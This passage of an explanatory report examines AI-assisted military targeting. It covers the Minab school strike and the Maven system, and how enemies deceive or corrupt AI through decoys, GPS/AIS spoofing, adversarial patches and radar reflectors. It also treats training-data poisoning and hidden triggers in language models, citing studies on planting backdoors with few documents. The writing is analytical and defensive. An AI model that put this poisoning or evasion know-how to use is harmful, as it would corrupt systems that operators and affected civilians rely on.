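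| US senators, from press reports | About 120 children, at least 175 people in total | Office of Senator Schiff |

The best-supported minimum toll is 157, because Airwars identified that many victims by name: 123 children, all 13 or younger, and 34 adults. The higher Iranian numbers are harder to assess because Iran shut down the internet on the first day of the war and most foreign journalists could not enter the country. The number 168 also appears both as a total and as a count of children alone. Someone may have mistaken one for the other, which would explain a toll of 182.

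### How a sound model gives a false recommendation

A program that ranks targets relies on the records in its database. If the record for a building is wrong, the recommendation will be wrong every time, however well the program did in tests.

Records become less reliable with age even if every one was right at the start. If a share *h* of buildings changes use each year, the share of entries still correct after *t* years is

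(1 − *h*)^*t*.

Without fresh checks, the share of correct entries can only fall. If 1 percent of buildings change use each year, about 90 percent of entries are still correct after 10 years and about 82 percent after 20. The real rate for military buildings in Iran is unknown, and most buildings that change use don't become schools.

An old target list is also biased toward attacking sites that no longer matter or are now civilian. It contains only sites that someone once judged to be military, so an entry becomes a false target when its site stops being military. Stale records make the military miss new targets too, such as a school that has become a barracks, but those sites are not on the strike list.

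Checking a recent image may not correct a false record if the analyst looks for the wrong thing, as the previous section's rule for updating odds shows. Suppose the record makes an analyst 95 percent sure that a building is military, which is odds of 19:1. A detection model that only finds a building at the coordinates leaves those odds unchanged, because a school is also a building. Now suppose the analyst looks for a playground in the same image instead, and that one is visible at 80 percent of schools but only 1 percent of military buildings. Finding one multiplies the odds by 1/80, which lowers the probability that the building is military to about 19 percent.

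Repetition can make an outdated record seem better supported than it is. A map symbol, a place on a ranked list and a written summary may look like three pieces of evidence that a site is military. If all of them come from one database entry, they provide no more evidence than that entry alone.

Speed affects both how many bad entries reach a commander and how many of them anyone notices. If *N* is the number of proposed targets, *s* the share with a stale record and *c* the share of those errors that reviewers catch, then

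errors that get through = *N* × *s* × (1 − *c*).

According to CSIS, Maven helped US forces strike ten times as many targets on the first day of the Iran war as was possible before the system existed. Suppose a staff has 200 hours to check 100 targets, and 2 percent of the records are stale. With two hours per target, reviewers catch 90 percent of the errors, so on average 0.2 false targets get through. If the same staff must check 1,000 targets in the same time, each target gets 12 minutes. If reviewers then catch only 30 percent of the errors, an average of 14 false targets get through, 70 times as many. The longer list accounts for a tenfold increase, and the weaker checks account for a further sevenfold increase.

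These numbers are invented, and a faster system need not weaken checks. If software assembles a list of 100 targets in minutes, analysts can use the hours they save to look at each site again. The danger comes from using all of that time to strike more targets.

### Did AI contribute to the strike?

Within two weeks of the strike, officials told The New York Times that human error was the probable cause and that new technology was unlikely to be at fault. A week later, Albergotti (2026) made a fuller case in the news outlet Semafor, in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*. Former military officials and people familiar with aspects of the campaign told him that the Guard compound had probably been on a target list that the United States had compiled over decades, and that the military mostly uses AI to find unknown or moving targets. They blamed the deaths on analysts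 who failed to notice or record the school.

Much of this account describes what normally happens. The former officials said reviewers would have checked the target 24 to 48 hours before the strike, and would have sent anything odd for computer analysis that looks for changes between satellite images. They didn't know whether anyone had done so in this case. The article also appeared in March, before investigators submitted their findings to Central Command in April.

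Bloomberg's investigation of September 2026, as reported by EconoTimes, cites people involved in the Pentagon's inquiry who said that military records still labeled the site as a Guard facility and that Maven included it among the sites it recommended for attack on the first day. They also said that some Central Command personnel placed too much confidence in Maven's recommendations. Maven had cut work on target lists from hours to minutes, but Bloomberg did not report that the software ordered the attack. *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) describes the same findings as a chain of failures that included outdated intelligence, a wrong classification, shortened timelines and heavy reliance on AI. Bloomberg also reported that specialists in civilian harm never assessed the site, and linked this to staff cuts.

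Bloomberg's sources were closer to the evidence than Semafor's, and they spoke later. But they were still anonymous and described a document that nobody outside the government can check. Self-interest could also distort both accounts, since officers who approved the target might prefer to say the software misled them, and people with a stake in Maven might prefer to blame the officers.

The two accounts agree, though, that people created the outdated record and failed to correct it. They conflict only over what happened next, and both could be partly right, since Maven can recommend a site that has been on a list made by people for years. A former senior defense official told The Washington Post that he would be surprised if the facility had not already been on a target list. That makes it less likely that AI originally put the school in danger, but it doesn't establish whether Maven's recommendation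 moved the site onto the first day's list or made officers less inclined to question it.

Albergotti also argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, because it can take in far more information than people can. A scan of Iranian business listings turned up the school, so a program that searched the web for every target might well have found it. But software would run such a search only if someone assigned it the task, and there is no evidence that anyone had Maven check its targets this way before the strike.

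CNN reported that some software flagged the intelligence as old and that commanders overrode the alerts, which complicates both versions. One might expect officers who trusted their computers too much to heed those alerts as well. Perhaps they trusted recommendations that helped them meet a deadline and dismissed warnings that would have delayed them. It is also unclear whether the alerts appeared in Maven next to the recommendation or in a separate program that fewer people saw.

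In *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, the legal scholar Crootof (2026) faults the way the Pentagon chooses targets. Crootof argues that bad data leads to bad results with or without AI, but that AI produces them faster, in greater numbers and with added overconfidence. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) similarly treats AI as amplifying existing failures. This explanation fits the available evidence better than blaming only the analysts or only the software. However, the evidence that AI amplified this particular error is weaker than the evidence that the record was wrong. To prove amplification, investigators would need to show how high Maven ranked the school, what the screen displayed about the age of the record and how long anyone looked at it.

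Their report might contain those details. In October, Bloomberg reported that senior officials planned to hold it back until after the midterm elections in November. The Pentagon had announced no release date by October 23, and the report does not seem to have come out by early December. By comparison, after a US drone strike killed 10 civilians in Kabul in August 2021, the Pentagon took responsibility and gave details in less than a month.

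### The Chinese embassy in Belgrade

In 1999, during NATO's air war over Kosovo, a US airstrike hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese citizens. The CIA had wrongly identified the building as the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. The New York Times attributes the error to outdated maps and poor tradecraft. Military planners ordered the strike, assuming the CIA had verified the site.

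George Tenet, then the CIA's director, told Congress that database maintenance had "suffered in recent years as our work force has been spread thin". Shanahan made much the same complaint about a shortage of targeting staff 27 years later. In both cases, the people who ordered the attack relied on an agency's description of a building, and nobody established in time who was using it.

The Minab building had once been part of a military base, so its entry was once correct, and new imagery could have exposed the change of use. The error in Belgrade was slightly different. The embassy had never been the arms agency's headquarters, so the CIA's identification was wrong from the start, although old maps contributed to it. To catch that error, planners would first have had to question whether they had the right building.

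The 1999 Belgrade bombing shows that a bad database can lead to the bombing of a protected building without any modern AI, so removing Maven would not remove the danger. But one bombing gives no error rate, so it is little help in estimating how often such errors will occur when a military strikes a thousand targets in a day. Misidentification was also common before Maven. Crootof cites a study of more than 2,000 incidents that attributed half of all cases of civilian harm in Afghanistan to misidentification.

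### What Central Command changed afterwards

Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to Maven after the strike, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which summarizes another Bloomberg report. The system can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag anomalies and inconsistencies, and help analysts judge whether a building is in military or civilian use. Analysts also receive more open-source intelligence (information anyone can obtain), and the command strengthened its procedures for reviewing and updating planned targets before a strike. Some targeting experts had proposed automatic checks against public services such as Google Maps, with mismatches sent to a person.

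Such a comparison would have had a good chance of flagging the Minab school, which was visible in public imagery and had its own website. The comparison works because it uses evidence from outside the targeting database. A language model that only checked the old entry for consistency would have added no new evidence.

The checks also create work for analysts. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 planned targets are now civilian, and that the software flags 9 of them along with 10 percent of the other 990. Analysts receive 108 flags, and only one in twelve is a real mistake. The check is still worth having, because investigating 108 sites is much easier than investigating 1,000. But after a few dozen false alarms, a commander in a hurry will be tempted to approve the remaining flagged targets without investigation. Commanders had already bypassed warnings before the Minab strike, so a better alert may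 matter less than a rule that keeps an old target off the list until someone has looked at it again. The reported changes strengthen review before a strike, but it is unclear whether a commander can still waive it.

Maven also cannot correct the military's authoritative databases. An analyst may learn from Maven that a building is a clinic and drop the target, but unless someone also corrects the database entry, the next planner to consult it will find the same false description. Something similar happened in 2019, when one tool had the correct information but another still had the error.

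Commanders may have learned less from the strike than they could have. Cohen reports that Central Command allowed only a handful of officers to see the inquiry's interviews while strikes on Iran continued. As of early July, the Pentagon had not ordered the last stage of its usual damage assessment, in which DIA analysts would review all the relevant imagery and intelligence. A US official told CNN that the independent investigation was meant to replace that stage, but CNN's sources said both could have gone ahead at the same time.

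## How can an enemy deceive a system that is already in use?

In Minab the US military misled itself with an old record. An enemy can also supply misleading information without breaking into a computer. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), part of a study for the US Air Force, warns that camouflage, concealment and deception can work even against an AI system with strong cyber defenses. Deceiving a model this way, without altering it, is called evasion.

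An enemy can disguise or fake objects, or transmit false data. It can put a net over a launcher, build a wooden one or paint a truck. A camera records these objects accurately, but software or a person then misinterprets the picture. False data includes fake satellite-navigation signals and position reports from ships that don't exist. A camera can expose a false position report by showing that no ship is there, but it can't expose a well-made wooden launcher.

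### Hiding a target and creating one

Human approval before a strike protects much better against decoys than against concealment. An analyst can inspect the recommendation that a decoy triggers, but if an enemy hides a real target, the system makes no recommendation and the analyst has nothing to review.

In the earlier example of 10,000 vehicles, the detector correctly flagged 450 of 500 military vehicles and wrongly flagged 190 civilian ones. If the enemy adds 200 decoys that fool the detector as often as real vehicles do, the analyst gets 180 more false flags, and precision falls from 70 to 55 percent. If the enemy instead hides half of its vehicles completely, precision falls to 54 percent. The decoys lengthen the list from 640 flags to 820, but concealment shortens it to 415. A commander may conclude from the shorter list that the enemy has left, and send troops or aircraft into the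 area.

An enemy can also make a real target look more important than it is. Russia has fitted mock-ups of air-to-air missiles to some of its Shahed drones, according to Kyiv Post's *Russia Fits Fake Missiles on Shahed Drones to Mislead Ukrainian Defenses*. A drone with a real missile can threaten the aircraft that hunt it, so defenders give it priority. The Ukrainian electronics expert Serhiy Beskrestnov expects that "everyone will try to destroy such an 'important' target". Defenders who correctly identify the drone may still send their interceptors after it while others get through. Any software that ranks threats by their weapons would make the same mistake, though there is no report of this happening.

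### Adversarial examples

Ordinary camouflage works on people as well as machines. An adversarial example is aimed at the model's arithmetic. It is an input that somebody has changed slightly, choosing the change that makes the model's error as large as possible:

maximize L(*f*(*x* + *δ*), *y*), subject to ‖*δ*‖ ≤ *ε*.

Here *x* is the original image, *y* its correct label and *δ* the change. The loss, L, measures how far the model's output for the changed image, *f*(*x* + *δ*), is from the correct label. The size of the change, ‖*δ*‖, may not exceed the limit *ε*. Developers train a model by adjusting it to reduce much the same loss on fixed images, but an attacker adjusts the image to increase the loss and leaves the model unchanged.

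Small changes to each pixel can have a large combined effect because an image has so many pixels. Suppose a model scores "launcher" 2.2 points above "truck", which gives a confidence of 90 percent under the formula for two labels. The image has 10,000 pixels, and a barely visible change to any one of them moves the difference by 0.0003 points, up or down. Random changes of that size to every pixel mostly cancel out, typically moving the difference by only about 0.03 points, so confidence stays at 90 percent. An attacker who chooses the direction of each change can lower the difference by 3 points, to −0.8. Confidence in "launcher" then drops to 31 percent, and the model labels the image a truck. Real models are more complicated than a simple sum, but small, well-chosen changes can accumulate in them too.

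In war, an attacker usually has to alter a physical object because they can't edit the pixels inside an opponent's camera. The usual method is a patch, a printed pattern that can be as conspicuous as the attacker likes but covers only a limited area. The pattern has to work after printing, from a distance, and in changing light. In a well-known demonstration, researchers altered a stop sign so that a model classified it as a speed limit sign.

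### Tires, stripes and decoys

In the fall of 2023, after repeated Ukrainian drone attacks on its Engels-2 air base, Russia began to lay tires on the wings of the bombers parked there. Schuyler Moore, then the chief technology officer of US Central Command, said a year later that with tires on top of the wings, "a lot of computer vision models have difficulty identifying that that's a plane". Some observers had thought the tires were crude armor, but The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* treats her remark as confirmation that they were a defense against missiles that compare the scene below with stored images.

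Moore gave no test results, and The War Zone reports no case in which the tires made a weapon miss. Her remark is good evidence of the tires' purpose but weak evidence of how well they work. Some image-matching missiles may not use machine learning.

She was more concerned about how long it takes to respond. Users might need six months to label new pictures and retrain a model, and the enemy could then put something else on the wings the next day. Russia has also painted silhouettes of bombers on the tarmac at Engels-2, probably to draw missiles away from the real ones. A model that had learned to recognize planes under tires would still need to learn to ignore the paintings.

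In 2026 Russian forces began painting vivid stripes on military trucks in occupied Ukraine, similar to the "dazzle" camouflage of First World War ships. In *Zebra Trucks*, experts told Chapple that the stripes could confuse the AI on Ukrainian drones. Todd Humphreys, an aerospace engineer at the University of Texas at Austin, said that the painted trucks no longer look like the images the classifier learned from. This is deliberate covariate shift. Humphreys also thinks any one pattern would work only briefly, presumably because images of striped trucks would soon be added to the training data. Novak (2026), in the Croatian news report *Ovako odsad izgledaju ruska vojna vozila*, adds that many people doubt the tactic because human operators still take part in the key decisions. Striped trucks are, if anything, easier for a person to spot. Neither report gives a count of drones that missed.

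The evidence for decoys is better, but it concerns people and ordinary sensors. On January 26, 2026, a Russian drone hit a full-size model of an F-16 fighter at Ukraine's Kanatove airfield, and the Russian unit confirmed that the jet was a mock-up, according to SOFX's *Russia’s Rubicon Drone Unit Strikes Decoy F-16 at Ukrainian Airfield*. According to UNITED24 Media, the drone could reportedly be steered in real time over a Starlink satellite link, so a human mistake is more likely than a software one. It is unclear whether the operators knew the jet was fake before the strike.

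Russia uses decoys on a much larger scale in its drone attacks. Ukrinform's *AP* summarizes a 2024 Associated Press investigation into Operation False Target, a Russian plan to fly armed drones among unarmed ones that look identical on radar. Beskrestnov estimated that decoys made up more than half of the drones launched at Ukraine. Defenders have seconds to decide which to shoot at. One type of decoy carries a live camera that locates air-defense batteries, so it is useful to Russia even when it is shot down (ABC News' *Operation False Target* carries the full investigation). Ukraine also sends decoys through Russian air defenses, according to two Ukrainian military sources cited in Euromaidan Press' *Russians discover Ukraine uses decoy drones, just like them*.

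Here the radar is working as designed, but the decoy returns the same echo as an armed drone. Replacing the human operator with a better classifier would not help, because the classifier could not distinguish the two drones if it received only that echo.

Military professionals disagree about how good a decoy has to be. General David Allvin, then the US Air Force's chief of staff, said in 2024 that nobody could expect an inflatable F-35 alone to fool advanced algorithms. He wanted decoys that also imitate the activity around a real aircraft. Modern War Institute's *False Targets, Real Survivability* argues that medium-quality decoys suffice, even against an opponent with better surveillance than Russia's, because jamming and limited processing power restrict what that opponent can examine. The required quality probably depends on how long the opponent examines the decoy. A decoy that an hour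 of study would expose can survive a three-minute review, so a faster targeting process makes lower-quality decoys more useful.

Both sides seem to have practiced deception around the Iran war, though much of the evidence is thin. Michigan Public (2026) reported that before the first strikes, American warplanes parked in southern Israel to distract Iran while Israeli jets prepared to take off from a base in the north. Ynetnews' *Not just missiles and jets* describes inflatable aircraft and staged movements of armored vehicles meant to mislead Iranian analysts reading satellite images. These deceptions were aimed at people, and neither report mentions an Iranian AI system.

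In March 2026, a widely shared satellite picture seemed to show that US forces had bombed aircraft painted on an Iranian runway. Manojlović (2026), in *Image of Painted Iranian Aircraft Strike Was Created Using AI*, found that the picture was fake. Many people online also believed that a helicopter in an Israeli strike video was a decoy, but there was no official confirmation of this. Claims that cheap decoys fooled an advanced military spread easily, which is a reason to be careful with all of them.

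### False positions around the Iran war

Satellite-navigation receivers work out their position from faint signals sent by satellites thousands of kilometers away. Jamming drowns out those signals with noise, so the receiver can no longer work out its position. In spoofing, a nearby transmitter sends counterfeit signals in their place, and the receiver gives a wrong position and may show no sign of trouble.

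Windward's *GPS Jamming Disrupts 1,100 Ships in the Middle East Gulf* reports that more than 1,100 ships in the Gulf region suffered interference in a single 24-hour period after the war began. Windward sells ship-tracking software, so it benefits from alarm about the problem, but other reports describe the same pattern. Ships falsely appeared to be at airports, on Iranian soil and at a nuclear power plant. DefenseMirror's *Ship Clusters Appear near Strait of Hormuz* (2026) describes clusters of more than 200 ships, some apparently moving at over 100 knots, far faster than any cargo ship. Harding's *Ship captains told to refresh navigation skills as Iran steps up jamming* (2026) reports that in November the interference was still affecting up to 1,000 ships a day, and shipping companies were retraining crews in traditional navigation.

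In Scientific American's *Why ships in the Strait of Hormuz can’t trust their navigation screens*, Humphreys says that a seasoned crew realizes something is wrong when the screen shows the ship circling on land. The crew can then use binoculars, the shoreline and a radar that doesn't depend on GPS. The worse problem is that each ship also broadcasts the false position through the automatic identification system (AIS), which uses the same GPS receiver. Other captains, tracking companies ashore and everyone else who relies on AIS then see the false position too.

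Windward found that some ships with false positions in Iranian ports set off "false positive" alerts for banks, charterers and insurers that have to avoid dealings with Iran. This is the closest public example to a mistaken automated recommendation, although Windward doesn't specify how much of a role software played in producing the alerts. A military program that looked for ships helping Iran would wrongly flag the same ships if it used the same feed. The spoofer may not have intended to implicate innocent ships. Humphreys suspects that the circles are just the default setting of a cheap device, and the spoofing may have been a defense against guided weapons.

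In late November 2026, somebody apparently invented a supertanker called the *Khat Shekan*, Persian for "Line Breaker". It appeared on tracking sites and seemed to sail past the US blockade, which no Iranian tanker had done since July. Analysts soon concluded that it probably did not exist. gCaptain's *Fake Iran Tanker Highlights Uncertainty Around Hormuz Traffic* (2026) reports that it had no International Maritime Organization number (a ship's permanent identifier) and no record of earlier voyages, and that it was missing from several other tracking platforms. Satellite images showed no ship making the reported movements, according to FleetLeaks' *Spoofed AIS Tanker Signal Poses as Iranian Ship at Hormuz* (2026).

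The *Khat Shekan* fooled some websites for a day or so, and there is no sign that it fooled a military system. It was also easy to detect, because one supertanker with no history is conspicuous and analysts had time to look it up. A spoofer who copied the identity of a real ship would pass the database checks. Smugglers of Iranian oil did this before the war, sometimes using the identities of scrapped ships.

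A ship can also try to hide by switching AIS off. *Dark Transits in Hormuz* (Sharma, 2026) points out that this removes only the easiest public way to identify the ship, since radar and satellites can still find it. But switching AIS off also makes the data harder to interpret. Before the war, a tanker that went silent near Iran was often a smuggler. During the war, tankers with Western ties also went silent while crossing the strait, probably for safety. A model that still treated silence as a sign of smuggling would flag them.

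### Tests of adversarial patterns

No public report shows anyone using a mathematically optimized pattern against a military AI system in combat. The evidence for such patterns comes from experiments, and two recent ones cover the sensors that matter most for targeting from above.

Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, tested patches against YOLOv3, a widely used detector that they trained to find cars in overhead images. A program adjusted each patch's pattern to lower the detector's confidence that any car was present, while keeping it fairly smooth and its colors printable. The patches lay on the car's roof or on the ground around it.

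When Woo and Lee inserted the patches into images by computer, the ground patches worked best, cutting the detector's confidence by 86 percent on average, compared with 73 percent for the roof patches. An optimized roof patch lowered the detector's score on a standard measure of accuracy from 56 to 6. A random pattern on the roof lowered it to 20, so most of the drop came from covering the roof with something unusual. Woo and Lee credit the optimization with most of the damage, which fits their confidence measurements better than these accuracy scores.

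The outdoor tests used printed patches with three cars, filmed from about 40 meters up a building and from a drone at about 60 meters. The paper's table of these results cites a 2022 study by Du and colleagues, so the measurements may come from that study. At the roadside site, a roof patch cut the detector's confidence to between 20 and 34 percent of its normal level. Ground patches were less effective, cutting it to 43 and 75 percent, probably because small errors in placement and angle spoil a pattern that has to line up with the car. In a car park, roof patches cut confidence to between 21 and 75 percent, depending on the car and the light.

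These figures measure the average change in the detector's confidence, not the share of cars that escaped detection. If a detector is normally 90 percent confident and reports anything above 50 percent, a patch that cuts confidence to a quarter of its normal level hides the car, but one that cuts it to three quarters doesn't. Averages can also obscure brief failures of the patch. The camera recorded 25 frames a second, and a drone operator may need only a few good frames to notice a vehicle. A poster on a roof may also cover just a few pixels when seen from a high-flying drone or a satellite.

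*SAIPAS* (Lemeire, Law and colleagues, 2025) simulated an attack on programs that identify military vehicles in synthetic aperture radar images. This radar builds an image from echoes collected along a flight path, and it works at night and through clouds. The attack places metal corner reflectors, which return a strong echo, on and around the vehicle. It counts as successful if the program identifies the type of vehicle correctly without the reflectors but incorrectly with them.

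| Simulated condition | Share of images misidentified |
| --- | --- |
| Four reflectors, random placement | 7.4% |
| Three reflectors, optimized, viewing angle unknown | 40.7% |
| Four reflectors, optimized, viewing angle unknown | 69.1% |
| Eight reflectors, optimized, viewing angle unknown | 82.2% |
| One reflector, optimized, viewing angle known exactly | 99.2% |

The program under attack was 99.6 percent accurate on ordinary test images. Unlike with the roof patches, random placement had almost no effect, so nearly all of the attack's effect came from the optimization. But getting the vehicle type wrong does not necessarily protect the vehicle, since a howitzer mistaken for a tank is still on the target list.

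Radar images are also hard for people to read. An analyst can see that a striped truck is a truck, but may not be able to tell from a radar image that the software has named the wrong vehicle. Human review is therefore likely to catch fewer of these errors, if the attack works outside a simulation. Lemeire and colleagues note that nobody has yet demonstrated such an attack against a real radar.

### Would the attacks work in a war?

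These experiments arguably give the attacker too many advantages. Woo and Lee assumed complete knowledge of the detector, including its internal settings, which an army would not publish. The best radar result required the exact viewing angle. Lemeire and colleagues also note that their simulation ignores radar shadows and some of the echoes that bounce between the vehicle and the reflectors, that the best reflector positions might block hatches or optics, and that someone may have to realign everything if the vehicle moves. An army that can't position its howitzers precisely under fire is therefore unlikely to achieve the reported 69 percent.

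An attacker can train a substitute model, design a pattern that fools it, and hope the same pattern fools the real model. Such attacks can transfer because models that learn the same task often rely on similar features. Lemeire and colleagues tested this with five models. Reflector positions designed against one model, AConvNet, fooled another, AlexNet, in 76.9 percent of cases, more often than they fooled AConvNet itself. Patterns designed against the other models transferred less well, and MobileNetV2 resisted best whichever substitute the attacker used.

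Transfer only partly answers the objection. All five models learned from the same public collection of radar images. An enemy's substitute model would have to learn from different images than a secret military model did, and Lemeire and colleagues acknowledge that such differences may reduce transfer. If an army retrains its models often, a pattern that fooled one version may not fool the next. The attacker may also never find out whether the pattern worked, though seeing which trucks return gives a commander some evidence.

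The reply also leaves out the simplest option, tires and stripes, which require no knowledge of the enemy's model, only a guess that it was never trained on planes or trucks that look like that. The random patches in Woo and Lee's test suggest that this guess can be a good one. For some time, armies will probably gain more from paint, nets and decoys than from optimized patterns, except perhaps against radar, where crude methods did badly in simulation.

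### Combining sensors

Combining several kinds of sensor can help protect against deception, since a plywood launcher may look real on camera but return the wrong radar echo or give off no heat. An article in The Forge, an Australian military education site, recommends using independent kinds of data so that an attack on one channel doesn't disable the whole system. How much this helps depends on how the system combines the data.

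Suppose a camera and a radar each detect 90 percent of real launchers, and their errors are independent. Paint cuts the camera's detection rate to 20 percent but doesn't affect the radar. A plywood decoy fools the camera 80 percent of the time and the radar 10 percent. The table gives the chance that the system recommends a target under two rules.

| Object | Either sensor is enough | Both must agree |
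| --- | --- | --- |
| Real launcher, no deception | 99% | 81% |
| Real launcher, painted to fool the camera | 92% | 18% |
| Plywood decoy | 82% | 8% |

If a system reports a launcher only when both sensors agree, decoys rarely fool it, but the enemy can hide a real launcher by defeating just one sensor. If either sensor is enough, launchers are difficult to hide, but a decoy has to fool only one sensor. An army should require agreement before a strike if it fears hitting the wrong thing, and accept a warning from either sensor if it fears a surprise attack. One system can follow both rules, using the looser one to decide where to look again and the stricter one to decide what to attack.

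The calculation assumes that errors are independent, and that assumption failed around Hormuz. One false GPS signal corrupts both a ship's navigation screen and its AIS broadcast, so both show the same wrong position. A fusion program that counted them as separate sources would assign that position more confidence. A shore radar or a satellite image would be an independent source.

A false feed can also outvote a true one. A common method of fusion weights each source by its claimed accuracy:

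fused position = (*x*₁/*σ*₁² + *x*₂/*σ*₂²) / (1/*σ*₁² + 1/*σ*₂²),

where *x*₁ and *x*₂ are the two reported positions and *σ*₁ and *σ*₂ their typical errors. If AIS is normally accurate to 10 meters and a radar to 100, AIS gets 99 percent of the weight. When spoofing moves the AIS position by 20 kilometers, the fused position moves by 19.8, even though the radar was right. A sensible program would compare the two first and reject such a large mismatch, just as it would reject a cargo ship moving at 100 knots. A false position that drifted away slowly would be harder to reject.

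Even when the program detects a mismatch, it may be unable to determine which source is wrong. Kunertova (2026) warns in *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare* that foreign interference in complex systems can be hard to distinguish from an ordinary failure. A third source can resolve the mismatch if the enemy hasn't interfered with it. For navigation, the engineer Zak Kassas uses radio signals intended for other purposes, such as those from cell towers, and calls this "security by diversification". In a Pentagon exercise in the Mojave Desert, his lab guided a vehicle for nearly five kilometers during deliberate GPS jamming, with an error of a couple of meters.

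Extra sensors help least when the enemy deceives with real objects. More cameras or radars would only have confirmed that the American warplanes in southern Israel were real. Their presence falsely suggested that the attack would start there, and no sensor could have checked that. An enemy can also jam a radar or wait for clouds to block cameras, until the only sensor still working is the one the decoy was built to fool.

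## How can an enemy corrupt what a system learns or looks up?

Poisoning, unlike a decoy or a false signal, corrupts what a model has learned or the documents it looks up. A poisoned system can therefore give a wrong recommendation about an undisguised tank in good light, even when every sensor is working properly.

### What each kind of poisoning requires

The crudest attack lowers a model's overall accuracy. If an enemy adds thousands of tank pictures labeled as trucks to the training data, the model gets worse at telling tanks from trucks. Developers will probably notice because the model's test score will fall. They may not notice if the enemy also mislabeled the test pictures, because the model's wrong answers would then match the wrong labels.

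A hidden trigger, or backdoor, is harder to find. The enemy trains the model to behave normally except when a particular pattern appears. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes a face-recognition system that researchers trained in 2017 to accept anyone wearing a certain pair of glasses as an authorized user. A different pair had no effect. A military equivalent would be a detector that finds every tank except those with a certain mark on the roof.

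Ordinary tests miss the trigger because average accuracy hides failures on rare test pictures, as it did with fog. Suppose the model is right on 95 percent of ordinary pictures and 5 percent of marked ones. If no test picture has the mark, the model scores 95 percent, the same as a clean model. If one in 1,000 has it, the score is still 94.9 percent. In the field, the enemy decides which vehicles carry the mark, so the marked share can go from zero to nearly 100 percent on the day of an attack. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025), a research survey, describes high accuracy on clean examples as part of the attacker's goal.

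An enemy can also plant false documents where the model looks up information, without changing the model itself. This works faster than planting a trigger in the model, since a false document can affect answers the next day. It is also easier to undo, because deleting the document removes the problem, whereas a trigger remains until someone retrains or replaces the model.

| Attack | What the enemy must reach | Effect on an ordinary accuracy test |
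| --- | --- | --- |
| Lowering accuracy overall | Many training examples or their labels | The score falls |
| Hidden trigger | Some training examples, and later the scene or text in which the trigger has to appear | The score barely changes |
| False documents | The collection that the model searches | The score stays the same, because the model does |

Someone with access to a finished model's internal settings can plant a trigger without touching the training data, according to *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US intelligence research program. But an enemy may not need to break in. Labeled military data is scarce, and *Detecting and Eliminating Neural Network Backdoors Through Active Paths* (2026) warns that armed forces may therefore have to train on open datasets, which anyone could have tampered with.

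### The 250-document experiment

Language models are especially exposed because they learn from enormous amounts of public web text. Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control a fixed share of that text, such as 0.1 percent. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), that share would be about 155,000 documents of the length used in the experiment below, and larger models would require more.

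In October 2025, a team from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that the number of poisoned documents needed to corrupt a language model hardly grows with the model's size (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*). The team trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each model's training text. Each poisoned document contained a trigger phrase followed by random gibberish, to teach the model to produce gibberish whenever the phrase appeared and write normally otherwise.

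The team measured success by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely options for each next word. A rise of 50 after the trigger meant that the output had visibly broken down. With 250 documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, but with 100 the attack failed. The 250 documents made up 0.0035 percent of the training text for the 600-million-parameter model but only 0.00016 percent for the largest one, which had seen over 20 times as much clean text. The attack probably still worked on the largest model because the trigger phrase appeared only in those documents, so the additional clean text didn't contradict what the model had learned about it.

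The same pattern held in fine-tuning, the shorter training that adapts a finished model to a task. The team trained a model to refuse harmful requests unless they included a trigger. The number of poisoned examples mattered far more than the number of clean ones, even when the clean ones increased from 1,000 to 100,000. This result may matter more to armed forces than the main one, because they are more likely to adapt an existing model than to train one from scratch.

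The figure of 250 makes the experiment look like stronger evidence about sabotage than it is. Gibberish is harmless and easy to notice, and officers who received it would stop using the system. A trigger useful to an enemy would make the model change one assessment and still write fluently. Anthropic notes that earlier research found more complex behaviors harder to plant, and that it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models. The team also didn't test whether the gibberish trigger survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a related test, a trigger made a model switch from English to German, but further training on clean text gradually weakened the effect.

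A follow-up study a year later, *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), found that a harmful trigger planted by poisoning 0.1 percent of a model's training text can survive several further rounds of clean training. When one kind of trigger appeared, the largest model, with 4 billion parameters, still took the planted action at least once in 32 attempts on about 93 percent of prompts. A different trigger worked on only about 10 percent. The poisoned models of that size scored 58.5 percent on standard capability tests and the clean one scored 58.3 percent, so the tests did not reveal the poisoning.

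But 0.1 percent is a lot of text. When Hu and colleagues reduced the poison to 2,500 documents, the weaker trigger worked on only 1.4 percent of prompts, in a single training run. Since 2,500 is ten times the number of documents used in the earlier study, teaching a model a harmful action that survives full training probably takes far more poison than teaching it to produce gibberish.

An attacker must also get the documents into the training data, which Anthropic considers the attacker's main difficulty. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated the odds that a comment posted on a random web page would get through. About 3.4 percent of pages had comments, 72 percent of the planted comments survived the conversion of the page to plain text, and 5.5 percent of those survived quality filters, for overall odds of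 0.13 percent. An attacker would need roughly 190,000 attempts to get 250 documents through, which Graf and colleagues consider feasible with automation. They simulated the process with one openly published set of filters, and AI companies may use stricter ones.

Graf and colleagues also tested a general slant instead of a trigger, by planting text that favored one company over a competitor. In their largest model, this raised preference for that company by 19 percentage points, but fewer than 3 points remained after ordinary fine-tuning. Larger models generally kept less of the slant than smaller ones, whereas in Hu and colleagues' experiment, larger models kept more of the planted behavior. One possible explanation is that ordinary training often includes comparisons and opinions, which correct a slant, but never includes the trigger. If so, an enemy could more easily plant a lasting response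 to a rare phrase than a lasting tendency to, say, underrate its navy.

### Poisoned pictures of military vehicles

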